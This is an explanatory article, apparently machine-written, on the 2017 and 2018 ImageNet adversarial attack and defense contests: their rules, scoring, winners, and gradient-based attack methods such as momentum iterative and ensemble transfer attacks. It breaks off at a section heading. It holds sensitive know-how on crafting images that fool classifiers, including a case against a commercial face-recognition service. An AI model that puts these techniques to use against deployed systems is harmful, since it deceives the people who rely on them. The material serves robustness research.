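# ImageNet adversarial attack and defense contests of 2017 and 2018: rules, winners and later tests

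## Adversarial examples, attacker access and the three contests

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018) recounts the standard example. Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain altered a photograph of a panda with noise that most people would never notice, and an image classifier labelled the result a gibbon.

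In 2017 and 2018, three public contests pitted programs that make such images against classifiers built to withstand them. They were the NIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition ("the 2017 contest" below), the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses 2018 (CAAD 2018) and the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. NIPS and NeurIPS are the same conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, which changed its abbreviation in 2018. All three contests used photographs like those in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures in 1,000 classes.

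Each contest ranked defenses by how well they withstood the attacks that other people happened to submit under that year's rules. Most of these attackers could not inspect the defenses. It is harder to tell whether a high rank also predicted robustness against attackers who knew the defense, because the answer depends on how much an attacker may change an image and know about the defense.

### How far an attacker may change an image

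A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the rules allow. Under the L∞ norm, ε limits the change to each individual value. With ε = 16, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136, while a value of 250 may fall to 234 but can rise only to 255. An attacker may change all the values at once, and a 299 × 299 image, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 268,203 of them. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the same budget 16/255, or about 0.063.

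The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, and it can rank two perturbations in the opposite order from L∞. In a 64 × 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values, changing one value by 200 gives an L∞ size and an L2 distance of 200, while changing every value by 2 gives an L∞ size of 2 and an L2 distance of about 222. The 2017 contest and CAAD 2018 used L∞ and the Adversarial Vision Challenge used L2, so the L∞ and L2 robustness figures cannot be converted into one another.

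Neither measure covers every change an attacker could make to a picture. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) warn in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the organizers' report on the 2017 contest, that a model trained to resist small L∞ changes may still fail when someone makes large changes to background pixels, even if a person can recognize the picture just as easily.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are much harder on ImageNet, where many classes closely resemble each other. Getting the classifier to mistake one dog breed for a similar one is enough for an untargeted attack but usually useless for a targeted one.

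### How much an attacker may know

Kurakin and colleagues distinguish attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker has full access, including the architecture and trained weights, and can therefore compute the gradients, which show how each pixel value affects the model's output.

An attacker with query access can submit images and see the model's output. If the model returns a confidence for each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing a pixel slightly and measuring how the confidence shifts (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017, *Ensemble Adversarial Training*). If it returns only the predicted label, most small changes don't affect the output, so the attacker has to search for the points where one label changes to another. These label-only attacks are called decision-based attacks.

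In a transfer attack, the attacker can neither see nor query the target model, so they compute adversarial examples on another model and hope that these also work on the target.

Even with white-box access to a defense, including its weights, an attacker can run a weak attack, such as a standard gradient method that the defense happens to disrupt. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense, using knowledge of how it works, and is generally a more demanding test.

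### Three gradient attacks

Most attacks in the contests descend from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let $J(x, y)$ be the classifier's loss on image $x$ with label $y$, a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong about $y$. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once and takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y_{true})\right)$$

The sign function follows from treating the loss as linear near $x$. The change in loss is then the sum, over all pixel values, of each value's change times the slope of the loss with respect to that value. Under an L∞ budget, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, however small the slope. But a real loss surface curves, so the loss after one full-sized step can differ from this linear estimate.

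Iterated FGSM, also called the basic iterative method, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each of them:

$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{N+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_N^{adv} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_N^{adv}, y_{true})\right)\right\}$$

If a pixel value moves more than ε from its original, clipping sets it to the nearest value within ε. Suppose ε = 16, α = 1.6 and the attack runs for ten steps. A pixel that starts at 120 and whose slope stays positive ends at 136, just as under FGSM. If the slope turns negative after the sixth step, the value rises to 129.6 and then falls to 123.2, whereas FGSM would have moved it to 136. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y_{true}$ with the chosen wrong label and subtracts each step to reduce the loss on that label.

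Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update from a different starting point:

$$x_0^{adv} = x + u, \qquad u \text{ random, with every } |u_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Kurakin and colleagues say the name "projected gradient descent" (PGD) is confusing, because iterated FGSM also projects its steps back into the budget. PGD differs only in its random start, which makes the attack considerably stronger. Extra steps can also strengthen it, so an accuracy "under PGD" means little without the number of steps. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, tested their models with 10 to 2,000 steps.

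### Transfer, adversarial training and gradient masking

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another that the attacker has never seen. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the share that transfers varies from a few percent to almost all, depending on the two models and the data. Attackers can raise this share by computing the perturbation on several models together. The reasoning is that an image that fools all of them will probably fool another. An attacker who can query the target can also train a copy on the target's outputs and attack the copy.

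The most popular defense in the research literature at the time was adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples made during training. Tramèr and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$h^* = \arg\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_{true})}\left[\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(h(x^{adv}), y_{true}\right)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the classifier and $L$ its loss. The inner maximum finds the worst image within the budget, and the outer minimum finds the classifier that does best on such images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack such as FGSM or PGD to approximate it. PGD gives a better approximation than FGSM but needs much more computation. Early adversarial training on ImageNet used single-step attacks.

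Training on single-step attacks saved computation but had a bad side effect. A network can lower its training loss by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface near each image until the single-step attack points the wrong way. The second outcome is called gradient masking, where the gradients become useless to an attacker but the decision boundary hardly moves.

Tramèr and colleagues found that most of the apparent robustness of an adversarially trained Inception v3 network came from a misleading slope in the loss right next to each image. They used 10,000 test images and a perturbation budget of 16. A white-box single-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6%, against 69.6% on the same architecture without the defense. When they computed the perturbations on a different, undefended network and transferred them, the error rate rose to 36.3%, so an attacker without the weights did better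 than one who had them. When they added a small random step before the white-box attack's gradient step, the error rate reached 64.8%.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. For each training batch, the procedure generates adversarial examples from a randomly chosen source, either the network being trained or one of a few fixed networks trained beforehand. The network being trained cannot weaken the examples that come from the fixed networks. The researchers trained an Inception ResNet v2 network in this way and attacked it with examples generated from other networks not used in the training. The most damaging transfer attack produced an error rate of 27.0%, compared with 34.5% after ordinary adversarial training and 44.4% with no defense. The error rate on unaltered images rose only slightly, from 19.6% without a defense to 20.2%.

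The gain did not extend to stronger white-box attacks. Networks from ensemble adversarial training did about as badly as the older Inception v3 model against iterated attacks and against the single-step attack with a random start. The method was a defense against transfer attacks, the only kind the 2017 contest allowed against an unpublished defense.

### Why the organizers turned to contests

In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the proposal for the third contest, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) counted 11 papers on adversarial examples in 2014 and 612 in 2017. Most of the evidence for new defenses came from their inventors.

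Kurakin and colleagues explain that such evidence is hard to interpret because a defense has no fixed test set. In ordinary machine learning, measuring accuracy on a held-out test set is usually enough, but an attacker can send a defense any input. A defense that survives every attack its author tried may be strong, or the author may not have tried the right attack. Similarly, a new attack may look powerful only because its author implemented the opposing defense poorly. Researchers can make these mistakes in good faith. Kurakin, Goodfellow and a colleague had earlier concluded that their adversarially trained Inception v3 would resist black-box attackers, since multi-step attacks transferred poorly. Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, later showed with transfer results that it did not.

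In a contest, different people build the attacks and the defenses, and both sides have a reason to win. The organizers said a contest is "not as conclusive as a theoretical proof" but simulates a real attack much better than a test by the defense's own author.

The organizers of the third contest had a sharper reservation about the 2017 contest. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), their final report, compares robustness to cryptography, where a system earns trust by surviving attacks aimed specifically at it. Attackers in the 2017 contest could not query the defenses, so they had to make generic images that would fool as many models as possible, which are much easier to resist. Three of the organizers had also been running the Robust Vision Benchmark since August 2017, which gave attacks both confidence scores and gradients from each model. They considered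 that access useful for measurement but unrealistic as a security scenario, and placed the Adversarial Vision Challenge between the benchmark and the 2017 contest.

### The three contests side by side

CAAD 2018 was in effect a second edition of the 2017 contest. According to GeekPwn (2018), the hacking contest that hosted it, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, launched CAAD. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who won both attack tracks, describe the rules in *CAAD 2018* as nearly identical to those of 2017 apart from a larger perturbation and a tighter time limit. Xie and colleagues, who won the defense track, report that the scoring of defenses also changed. All three contests had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses.

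| | 2017 contest | CAAD 2018 | Adversarial Vision Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | July to 1 October 2017 | Registration 10 May to 31 August 2018; results 24 October | 18 July to 1 November 2018; results 9 November |
| Organizers | Google Brain, with Kaggle as host site | GeekPwn, with Kurakin, Goodfellow and Song | University of Tübingen, with Google Brain and EPFL; crowdAI as host site |
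| Images in final scoring | 5,000 secret ImageNet-compatible images | Secret ImageNet-like images | 500 secret images, 64 × 64 pixels, in the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| Attacker access to a submitted defense | None | None | Up to 1,000 queries per image, label only |
| Budget | L∞, ε = 4, 8, 12 or 16 | L∞, ε = 32 | No fixed limit; attacks minimize L2 distance |
| Score of a defense | Average accuracy over all attacks and images | Share of images classified correctly under every attack | Median, over images, of the smallest successful L2 perturbation from the top five attacks |
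| Sources | Kurakin and colleagues | GeekPwn; TechNode; Sharma and colleagues; Xie and colleagues | Brendel and colleagues |

Attackers could not see the weights or gradients of submitted defenses in any of the main scored tracks. For CAAD 2018, GeekPwn describes the target as an "unknown classifier", and Dong, Zhang and Yu, the runners-up in the untargeted track, call their method a "none-access black-box" attack in *CAAD 2018* (2018). White-box figures for the winners therefore come from tests outside the scored tracks. Some defenders, such as Xie and colleagues, ran these tests themselves. The organizers of the Adversarial Vision Challenge ran gradient-based attacks on the three winning defenses afterwards, and unconnected researchers ran other tests.

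GeekPwn also staged capture-the-flag rounds under the CAAD name, in Las Vegas in August 2018 and in Shanghai on 24 October, where teams attacked in real time in front of an audience. In Las Vegas, teams apparently could not probe each other's models. Alibaba Cloud's *Against the sample attack and defense Tsinghua University TSAIL team again won*, a rough machine translation and so a weak source, describes targeted attacks between randomly matched teams who had no information about an opponent's model, not even input-output pairs.

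GeekPwn's announcement of the Shanghai final did not state what level of access attackers would have. The winning team got Amazon's celebrity-recognition service to identify the television host Jiang Changjian as Arnold Schwarzenegger. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese hackers crack Amazon code so that anyone can be Arnold Schwarzenegger*, a member of the team had prepared with open-source FaceNet code, and the other five teams failed in about 90 attempts. Because the target was a commercial service rather than one of the submitted defenses, the result has no bearing on how those defenses would fare against informed attackers.

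Attackers also knew more than "no access" suggests. Most entrants lacked the resources to train a robust ImageNet classifier from scratch, so many defenses started from a public checkpoint, a file of trained weights that anyone could download. Tramèr and colleagues released their Inception ResNet v2 network after the first development round of the 2017 contest, and most of the top final defenses built on it. The second-placed defense randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to that network. The winning attack team included the same network among the models it used to compute its perturbations.

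An attack without queries against such a defense was close to a white-box attack on the classifier inside, except that the attacker didn't know what the defender had added around it. CAAD entrants knew even more about the defenses from the 2017 contest, because its rules had required competitors to publish their code. In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, the organizers released trained weights for three baseline models.

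## How the 2017 contest was run and scored

Entrants in the 2017 contest submitted programs, and the organizers at Google Brain ran them. According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017), the contest was one of five chosen from 23 proposals and offered no prize money, but the top entrants were invited to give a talk or show a poster at the conference.

An attack program read a folder of images and returned altered versions of them. Targeted attacks also received a target class for each image, but no attack received the true labels. Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile, who came second in both attack tracks, used a public classifier to predict each label and then attacked the predicted label. A defense read a folder of altered images and returned a label for each, without information about which attack had made the images or how large a change the attack had been allowed.

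The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. Brendel and colleagues count 153 people behind the untargeted attacks, 107 behind the targeted attacks and 187 behind the defenses.

### Images and rounds

The organizers, Kurakin and colleagues, wanted a hard, familiar task so that entrants could reuse existing classifiers, but they also wanted images that nobody had trained on. They collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset, labeled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier, and checked the labels by hand. They gave entrants 1,000 of these images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final.

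This way of labelling probably kept out many pictures that confuse classifiers. An ordinary Inception v3 network gets 22.0% of ImageNet's own test images wrong, according to Tramèr and colleagues, but Sharma and colleagues measured an error rate of only 3.1% on the contest's development images. Tramèr's group describes the test data as a deliberately "easy" subset of ImageNet, which fits the error rates but not the organizers' statement that the pictures were newly collected. Either way, a score of 95% in the contest was close to the accuracy that good classifiers reach on these images with no attack, and a defense with that score would do much worse on ordinary ImageNet images.

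The contest opened on 4 July 2017, and final entries were due on 1 October. Three optional development rounds, on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September, did not count towards the result. In each round the organizers ran all the current attacks against all the current defenses on the 1,000 development images, so teams could see how their programs did against the others and revise them. This feedback came only three times in two months, so it was much less than query access. Even so, the best entries increased their lead over the organizers' baselines (sample programs supplied for comparison) with every round.

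### One evaluation, step by step

The final evaluation went as follows:

1. The organizers split the 5,000 images into 50 batches of 100.
2. For each batch they drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. Every attack faced the same ε on a given batch.
3. They ran every attack on every batch and told it the value of ε. Targeted attacks also received the target classes.
4. They projected each returned image back into the budget.
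5. They ran every defense on every attack's images and counted the labels.

Because of the projection in step 4, an attack could not gain by exceeding the limit and did not risk disqualification for doing so by accident.

Sources disagree slightly about step 2. Sharma and colleagues say the value could be any whole number from 4 to 16, and the fourth-placed untargeted team, iwiwi, built its attack to handle each of those 13 values separately. The organizers' description of the evaluation lists only the four values in step 2.

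All the attacks finished before any defense ran, and each altered image then went unchanged to all 107 defenses. In the 2017 formulas, an altered image is therefore $a(I_k)$, which depends on the attack $a$ and the image $I_k$. In the later Adversarial Vision Challenge it also depends on the model $m$, and is written $\hat{s}_a(s, m)$.

Working in batches also gave defenses information that a deployed classifier would lack if it received pictures one at a time from different people. All 100 images in a folder came from the same attack with the same ε, so a defense could look for a pattern across them. In *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, the entrant toshi-k describes a defense that used statistics of the whole batch to choose between two ways of averaging predictions, one of them meant for attacks on the public network from ensemble adversarial training. It finished 23rd.

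### The time limit and failed runs

Each program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image. According to Sharma and colleagues, this included start-up time, and the machine had a Tesla K80 graphics card and 24 GB of memory. The organizers set the limit to contain their computing costs. Testing 107 defenses against 156 attacks on 50 batches required 834,600 defense runs. The organizers had 100 virtual machines on Google Cloud, each handling one program and one batch at a time. If every defense had used its full 500 seconds, those runs would have taken about 48 days.

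The limit constrained attackers much more than defenders. The top five defenses took a median of 51 to 129 seconds per batch. Four of the top five untargeted attacks took between 421 and 497 seconds, because they repeatedly computed gradients through several networks for every image. The other, iwiwi, took 76 seconds because its team, from the company Preferred Networks, had trained a neural network in advance to produce the altered images directly.

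The fifth-placed untargeted attacker, toshi-k, attacked three models and stopped at 15 iterations to finish in time, and notes that more models or iterations would easily have made the attack stronger. The contest thus tested defenses against attacks that entrants had cut down to five seconds per image, while a real attacker who cares about a particular image can spend hours on it.

If a program ran out of time, the organizers interrupted it and moved on to the next batch. An attack earned no points for images it failed to produce, and a defense earned none for images it failed to label.

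An attack counted towards the defenses' scores only if it had processed every image, and a defense counted towards the attacks' scores only if it had labelled every image. The organizers wanted to measure only classification accuracy, and without this rule an attacker could have gained from images that made a defense crash. An attack that timed out on one of its 50 batches could still score as high as 0.98 in its own track, but it no longer affected any defense's score.

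### The score formulas

Let $N$ be the number of images, $y_k$ the true label of image $I_k$, $A$ the set of attacks that completed every image, and $D$ the set of defenses that did. Vertical bars give the number of members in a set, so $|D|$ is the number of defenses that counted. The score of an untargeted attack $a$ was its success rate against each defense, averaged over the defenses:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\frac{\left|\{k : d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\}\right|}{N}$$

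For a targeted attack, which also received a target label $t_k$, the score was

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\frac{\left|\{k : d(a(I_k, t_k)) = t_k\}\right|}{N}$$

The score of a defense $d$ was

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{\left|\{k : d(a(I_k)) = y_k\}\right|}{N}$$

where $A$ contains both the untargeted and the targeted attacks. Each opponent has equal weight in these averages.

A targeted attack does not always score when a defense gets an image wrong. If the attack tries to make the defense label a cat as a bus and the defense answers "dog", neither scores, because only "bus" earns the attack a point and only "cat" earns the defense one.

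Defenses were scored against 145 attacks, judging by the published figures. The winning defense earned 691,044 raw points and a score of 0.953164, which implies a maximum of 725,000 points, or 145 attacks on 5,000 images each. Entrants had submitted 156 attacks (91 untargeted and 65 targeted), so 11 were left out, presumably because they failed to process every image. The second-placed team writes that its defense faced 156 attacks, but that figure includes the 11 that did not count toward its score.

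Dividing points by score also gives the number of defenses used to score the attack tracks. The best untargeted attack earned 410,363 points and a score of 0.781644, so the maximum was 525,000 points. At 5,000 points per defense, that is 105 defenses, which means only two of the 107 dropped out.

### Results by average score

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its defense put a trained denoiser in front of each of its classifiers. Kurakin and colleagues report these scores for the defense track:

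| Rank | Defense | Average score | Raw points | Median seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 691,044 | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 669,555 | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 663,259 | 97 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 661,172 | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 660,180 | 129 |
| 56 | Best baseline: Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training | 77.3% | 560,358 | 17 |

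The attack tracks came out as follows:

| Rank | Untargeted attack | Average score | Targeted attack | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | TSAIL | 40.2% |
| 2 | Sangxia | 77.7% | Sangxia | 36.9% |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun | 77.4% | FatFingers | 36.8% |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | Anil Thomas | 36.5% |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6% | WNP | 34.8% |
| Best baseline | FGSM (rank 44) | 34.6% | Iterated targeted attack, 20 steps (rank 24) | 20.0% |

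The best defense resisted attack 95.3% of the time, and the best attack succeeded 78.2% of the time. Both rates could be high because they were averaged over different opponents, many of them weak. The defense faced 145 attacks. Around half of the untargeted attacks did no better than FGSM, the single-step method from 2014, and well over half of the targeted ones did no better than their own baseline. The best attack faced 105 defenses, about half of which were no better than the baseline.

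Targeted attacks had another disadvantage, because their images seldom produced the chosen label on a network the attacker had not used. FatFingers tested this by making images to attack single models and trying them on others. The images lowered the other models' accuracy but almost never produced the target label. TSAIL saw no transfer of targeted attacks, so it aimed its entry at the public networks it expected defenders to use. Much of its 40.2% score therefore probably came from defenses built on those networks.

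Some of the gaps in the tables are small compared with how much a single opponent could affect a score. Each defense counted for 1/105 of an attack's score, or 0.95 percentage points, and TSAIL beat Sangxia in the untargeted track by 0.48 points. Each attack counted for 1/145 of a defense's score, or 0.69 points, and only 1.3 points separated second place from fifth in the defense track. A slightly different set of entrants could easily have changed the order. TSAIL's lead in the defense track was more secure, at just under three points.

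Equal weights also meant that an attack gained as much from fooling a poor classifier as from fooling a good one. Preferred Networks says its attack rose from fourth to first when a participant later re-ranked the attacks with a method modelled on PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. The company takes this as a sign that its attack did especially well against the top defenses.

### What a high average can show

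A defense that scored above 90% had withstood attack programs from dozens of teams on images it had never seen. That is good evidence that it can resist attackers who don't know which defense they face. Kurakin and colleagues similarly suggest that practical systems may be reasonably robust when attackers have no access to the model.

The 145 attacks were too similar to count as 145 independent tests. According to Sharma and colleagues, most entrants ran iterated gradient attacks against a group of models and drew on much the same small set of public networks. A defense that disrupted this kind of attack would have scored well against most of the entries.

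A single very good attack also has little effect on a defense's score. If someone had entered one more attack, built specially to defeat TSAIL's defense, and it had fooled that defense on all 5,000 images, TSAIL's average would have fallen from 95.3% to 94.7%. TSAIL would still have won, even if the second-placed defense had classified all the new images correctly. But an attacker would need only that one attack to break the defense. The organizers therefore computed worst-case scores after the contest, and these were far lower.

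More generally, the average can only be an upper limit on robustness to an informed attacker. For a defense that always gives the same answer to the same image, accuracy against the best possible attack within the budget is

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|x'-I_k\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_k}\left[d(x') = y_k\right]$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the budget for image $k$, and the square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. Thanks to the projection step, every image that an entrant's attack produced is one of the candidates $x'$. So $R(d)$ cannot be higher than the defense's accuracy against any one of the attacks, and hence cannot be higher than its average over all of them. But it can be much lower, even zero, and nothing in the contest puts a floor under it.

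The best baseline, the Inception ResNet v2 network from ensemble adversarial training, won the first development round against 70 entries. Tramèr and colleagues report that it scored 95.3%, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up, and had an accuracy of 97.9% on the unaltered images. They then published the weights, in a file dated 18 August 2017, so attackers had about six weeks to build the network into their programs. In the final, the same network scored 77.3% and came 56th.

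Not all of this drop is due to the published weights, since the attacks had also improved and the final used different images. But the model ranked first only while attackers could not see it. This also makes it hard to accept without qualification Brendel and colleagues' view that the 2017 contest had shown ensemble adversarial training to be an effective defense against transfer attacks. A model trained this way, used on its own and with its weights public, misclassified more than a fifth of the altered images.

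With iyswim's random resizing and padding in front of it, the same network scored 92.4%. The team took the 15-point gain as evidence that randomization makes a network much more robust, but acknowledged that attackers in the contest had not known about the added layers. We therefore can't tell from the contest scores whether the defense was hard to beat or nobody had yet tried to beat it.

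## The winning attacks of 2017

Attackers in the 2017 contest had to rely on transfer, and both standard gradient methods had a weakness. FGSM often fails even against the network that supplied the gradient. Iterated FGSM nearly always fools that network, but its images transfer worse. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compare this weaker transfer to overfitting, where the attacked networks act as the training data and an unseen network as the test data. The paper is TSAIL's own account of the method that won both attack tracks.

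### The momentum iterative method

Iterated FGSM discards each gradient as soon as it has taken the step. TSAIL's method keeps a running total $g$ of the gradients and follows the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)}{\left\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\right\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The total $g$ starts at zero. With $T$ iterations the step size is α = ε/T, so the steps cannot add up to more than the budget. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. With μ = 0, the method is iterated FGSM. TSAIL used μ = 1.0 and ten iterations in the untargeted track, which makes $g$ the sum of all the normalized gradients so far. In tests with μ between 0 and 2, transfer to other networks peaked at about 1.0. Above that value, the oldest gradients get the most weight, although the attack computed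 them furthest from the current image.

The denominator is the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Dividing by it gives the gradient from every iteration the same total weight. TSAIL added this step after noticing that the size of the gradient varied widely between iterations. The loss is nearly flat while a classifier gives the right label a high probability and gets much steeper once the classifier begins to fail, so without the division the later gradients could far outweigh the earlier ones.

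Take one pixel value that starts at 120, with ε = 16 and ten iterations, so that each step is 1.6. The numbers are invented, but of a plausible size for an image with 268,203 values:

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at this pixel value | 0.0003 | −0.001 |
| Sum of absolute slopes over the image | 50 | 500 |
| Normalized slope | 0.000006 | −0.000002 |
| Running total $g$ (μ = 1.0) | 0.000006 | 0.000004 |
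| Pixel under iterated FGSM | 121.6 | 120.0 |
| Pixel under the momentum method | 121.6 | 123.2 |

Iterated FGSM uses only the current slope, so it reverses at the second step and returns the pixel to its starting value. The momentum method keeps raising the pixel because its running total is still positive after that step. Without normalization, it would have lowered the pixel too, because the raw slopes add up to −0.0007. The momentum method can still reverse later if the slopes change enough. A third normalized slope of −0.000005 would bring the total to −0.000001, and the pixel would start to fall.

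### What momentum added

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven of their networks classified correctly, with ε = 16. Four of the networks had ordinary training. The other three came from ensemble adversarial training: two versions of Inception v3, called Ens3 and Ens4 below, and the Inception ResNet v2 that served as the best baseline in the contest. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified when the attack used only the ordinary Inception v3:

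| Network tested | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Momentum method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet v2-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, Ens3 | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception v3, Ens4 | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

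Adding momentum to iterated FGSM roughly doubled its transfer rate without lowering its success rate against the attacked network. As the researchers increased the number of iterations from one to ten, the images from iterated FGSM transferred less and less, while those from the momentum method kept a high success rate.

TSAIL's explanation is that networks have similar but not identical decision boundaries around an image, so one network may misclassify a small nearby region that no other network does. An attack that follows the local gradient at each step can easily end up in such a region, whereas momentum may carry it past. To support this explanation, the team measured the angle between successive steps and found that momentum kept the direction much steadier.

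The paper also offers a simpler explanation, which is that steadier steps cancel out less, so the final perturbation has a larger L2 norm. The pixel in the example above moved by 3.2 instead of 0. But size can't fully explain the better transfer. FGSM moves practically every value by the full ε, which makes its perturbations about as large as the budget permits, and they still transferred much less well than those from the momentum method.

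### Attacking eight networks at once

Against the adversarially trained networks, momentum on its own was not enough. None of the four ordinary networks yielded images that fooled the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 more than 15.7% of the time. TSAIL therefore attacked several networks together by fusing their logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities:

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

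Here $l_k(x)$ are the logits of network $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The attack treats the weighted sum as the output of a single classifier and computes the loss and gradient from it.

The untargeted entry combined eight networks. Seven had a weight of 1/7.25, or 13.8% each: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2, a ResNet v2 and the three networks from ensemble adversarial training. The eighth, an older adversarially trained Inception v3, had a weight of 0.25/7.25, or 3.4%. The ResNet v2 had 152 layers according to the team's paper, but 101 according to the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues. The attack ran ten iterations, so each image required 80 gradient computations, which used most of the time limit.

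Attackers can also average the networks' probabilities or their losses. Dong and colleagues compared the options by attacking three ordinary networks and testing on a fourth. With Inception v3 held out, the momentum method succeeded 87.9% of the time with fused logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. Fused logits also had the highest success rate with every other held-out network.

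The gradients may explain why fusing logits works better than averaging losses. When an untargeted attack averages losses, a network that is still confident in the right label contributes almost no gradient because its loss is nearly flat, while networks already fooled contribute the most. Fusing logits gives the whole group a single loss, so a confident network still contributes to the gradient in proportion to its weight.

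Momentum made the attack with fused logits more successful. In the same test on Inception v3, iterated FGSM with fused logits reached 72.1% without momentum, about 16 points less than with it. The proportional gain was larger when the team held out one adversarially trained network at a time and attacked the other six for 20 iterations. Success rose from 18.6% to 37.6% on Ens3, from 18.7% to 40.3% on Ens4, and from 9.9% to 23.3% on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2.

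The last figure is the most relevant to the contest. Even the winning method fooled that network less than a quarter of the time when it relied on transfer. It didn't need transfer in the contest because that network was one of the eight networks.

### Averaging over random transformations

Sangxia Huang's second-placed attack used no momentum. Huang tried to make the images transfer by computing each gradient on several slightly distorted copies of the picture. Kurakin and colleagues include Huang's description of the method. At each iteration the attack estimates

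$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[J\left(f_j(T_\theta(x)), \hat{y}\right)\right]$$

where $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the attacked networks, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, and $T_\theta$ is a random projective transformation. Eight numbers define such a transformation, which can shift, rotate, stretch and tilt the picture as if the camera had moved. Nobody can easily compute the average over all possible transformations, so the attack draws a few at random and averages their gradients. It then takes an ordinary sign step.

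Suppose the slope at one pixel is +3 on the upright picture and −1, −2 and −1 on three slightly rotated copies. Iterated FGSM would raise the pixel's value, but Huang's attack lowers it because the average slope over the four versions is −0.25. Averaging tends to cancel out changes that work only when every pixel is exactly in place. The changes that remain depend less on the details of one network, and they should also depend less on what a defender does to the image before classifying it.

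Huang saved time by changing the set of networks he attacked between iterations. The attack usually fooled undefended networks after three or four iterations, so there was little point in attacking them further. Adversarially trained networks took longer. Huang chose the step sizes and networks for each iteration by trial and error on the development images.

To test transfer, Huang took 18,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly, attacked seven networks with ε = 16, and held out three other networks. The attack fooled Inception v4 on 91.7% of the images, Ens3 on 62.8% and Ens4 on 58.1%.

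The last two rates are well above TSAIL's 37.6% and 40.3% on what appear to be the same two networks, even though TSAIL's test attacked more networks closely related to those two. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different images and attacked different networks. Huang also required only Inception v3 to classify the unaltered images correctly, so the other networks' ordinary mistakes count as successes for the attack.

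The contest results also fit the idea that the transformations helped against defenses with unfamiliar preprocessing. Huang's attack succeeded on at least 34.1% of the images against every defense, while the minimum for TSAIL's was 13.6%. However, toshi-k's fifth-placed attack did nearly as well as Huang's, with a minimum of 33.2%.

Huang's figures also show how much published weights helped attackers. The adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 was among the seven attacked networks, and the attack fooled it on 87.4% of the images.

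### A network trained to attack

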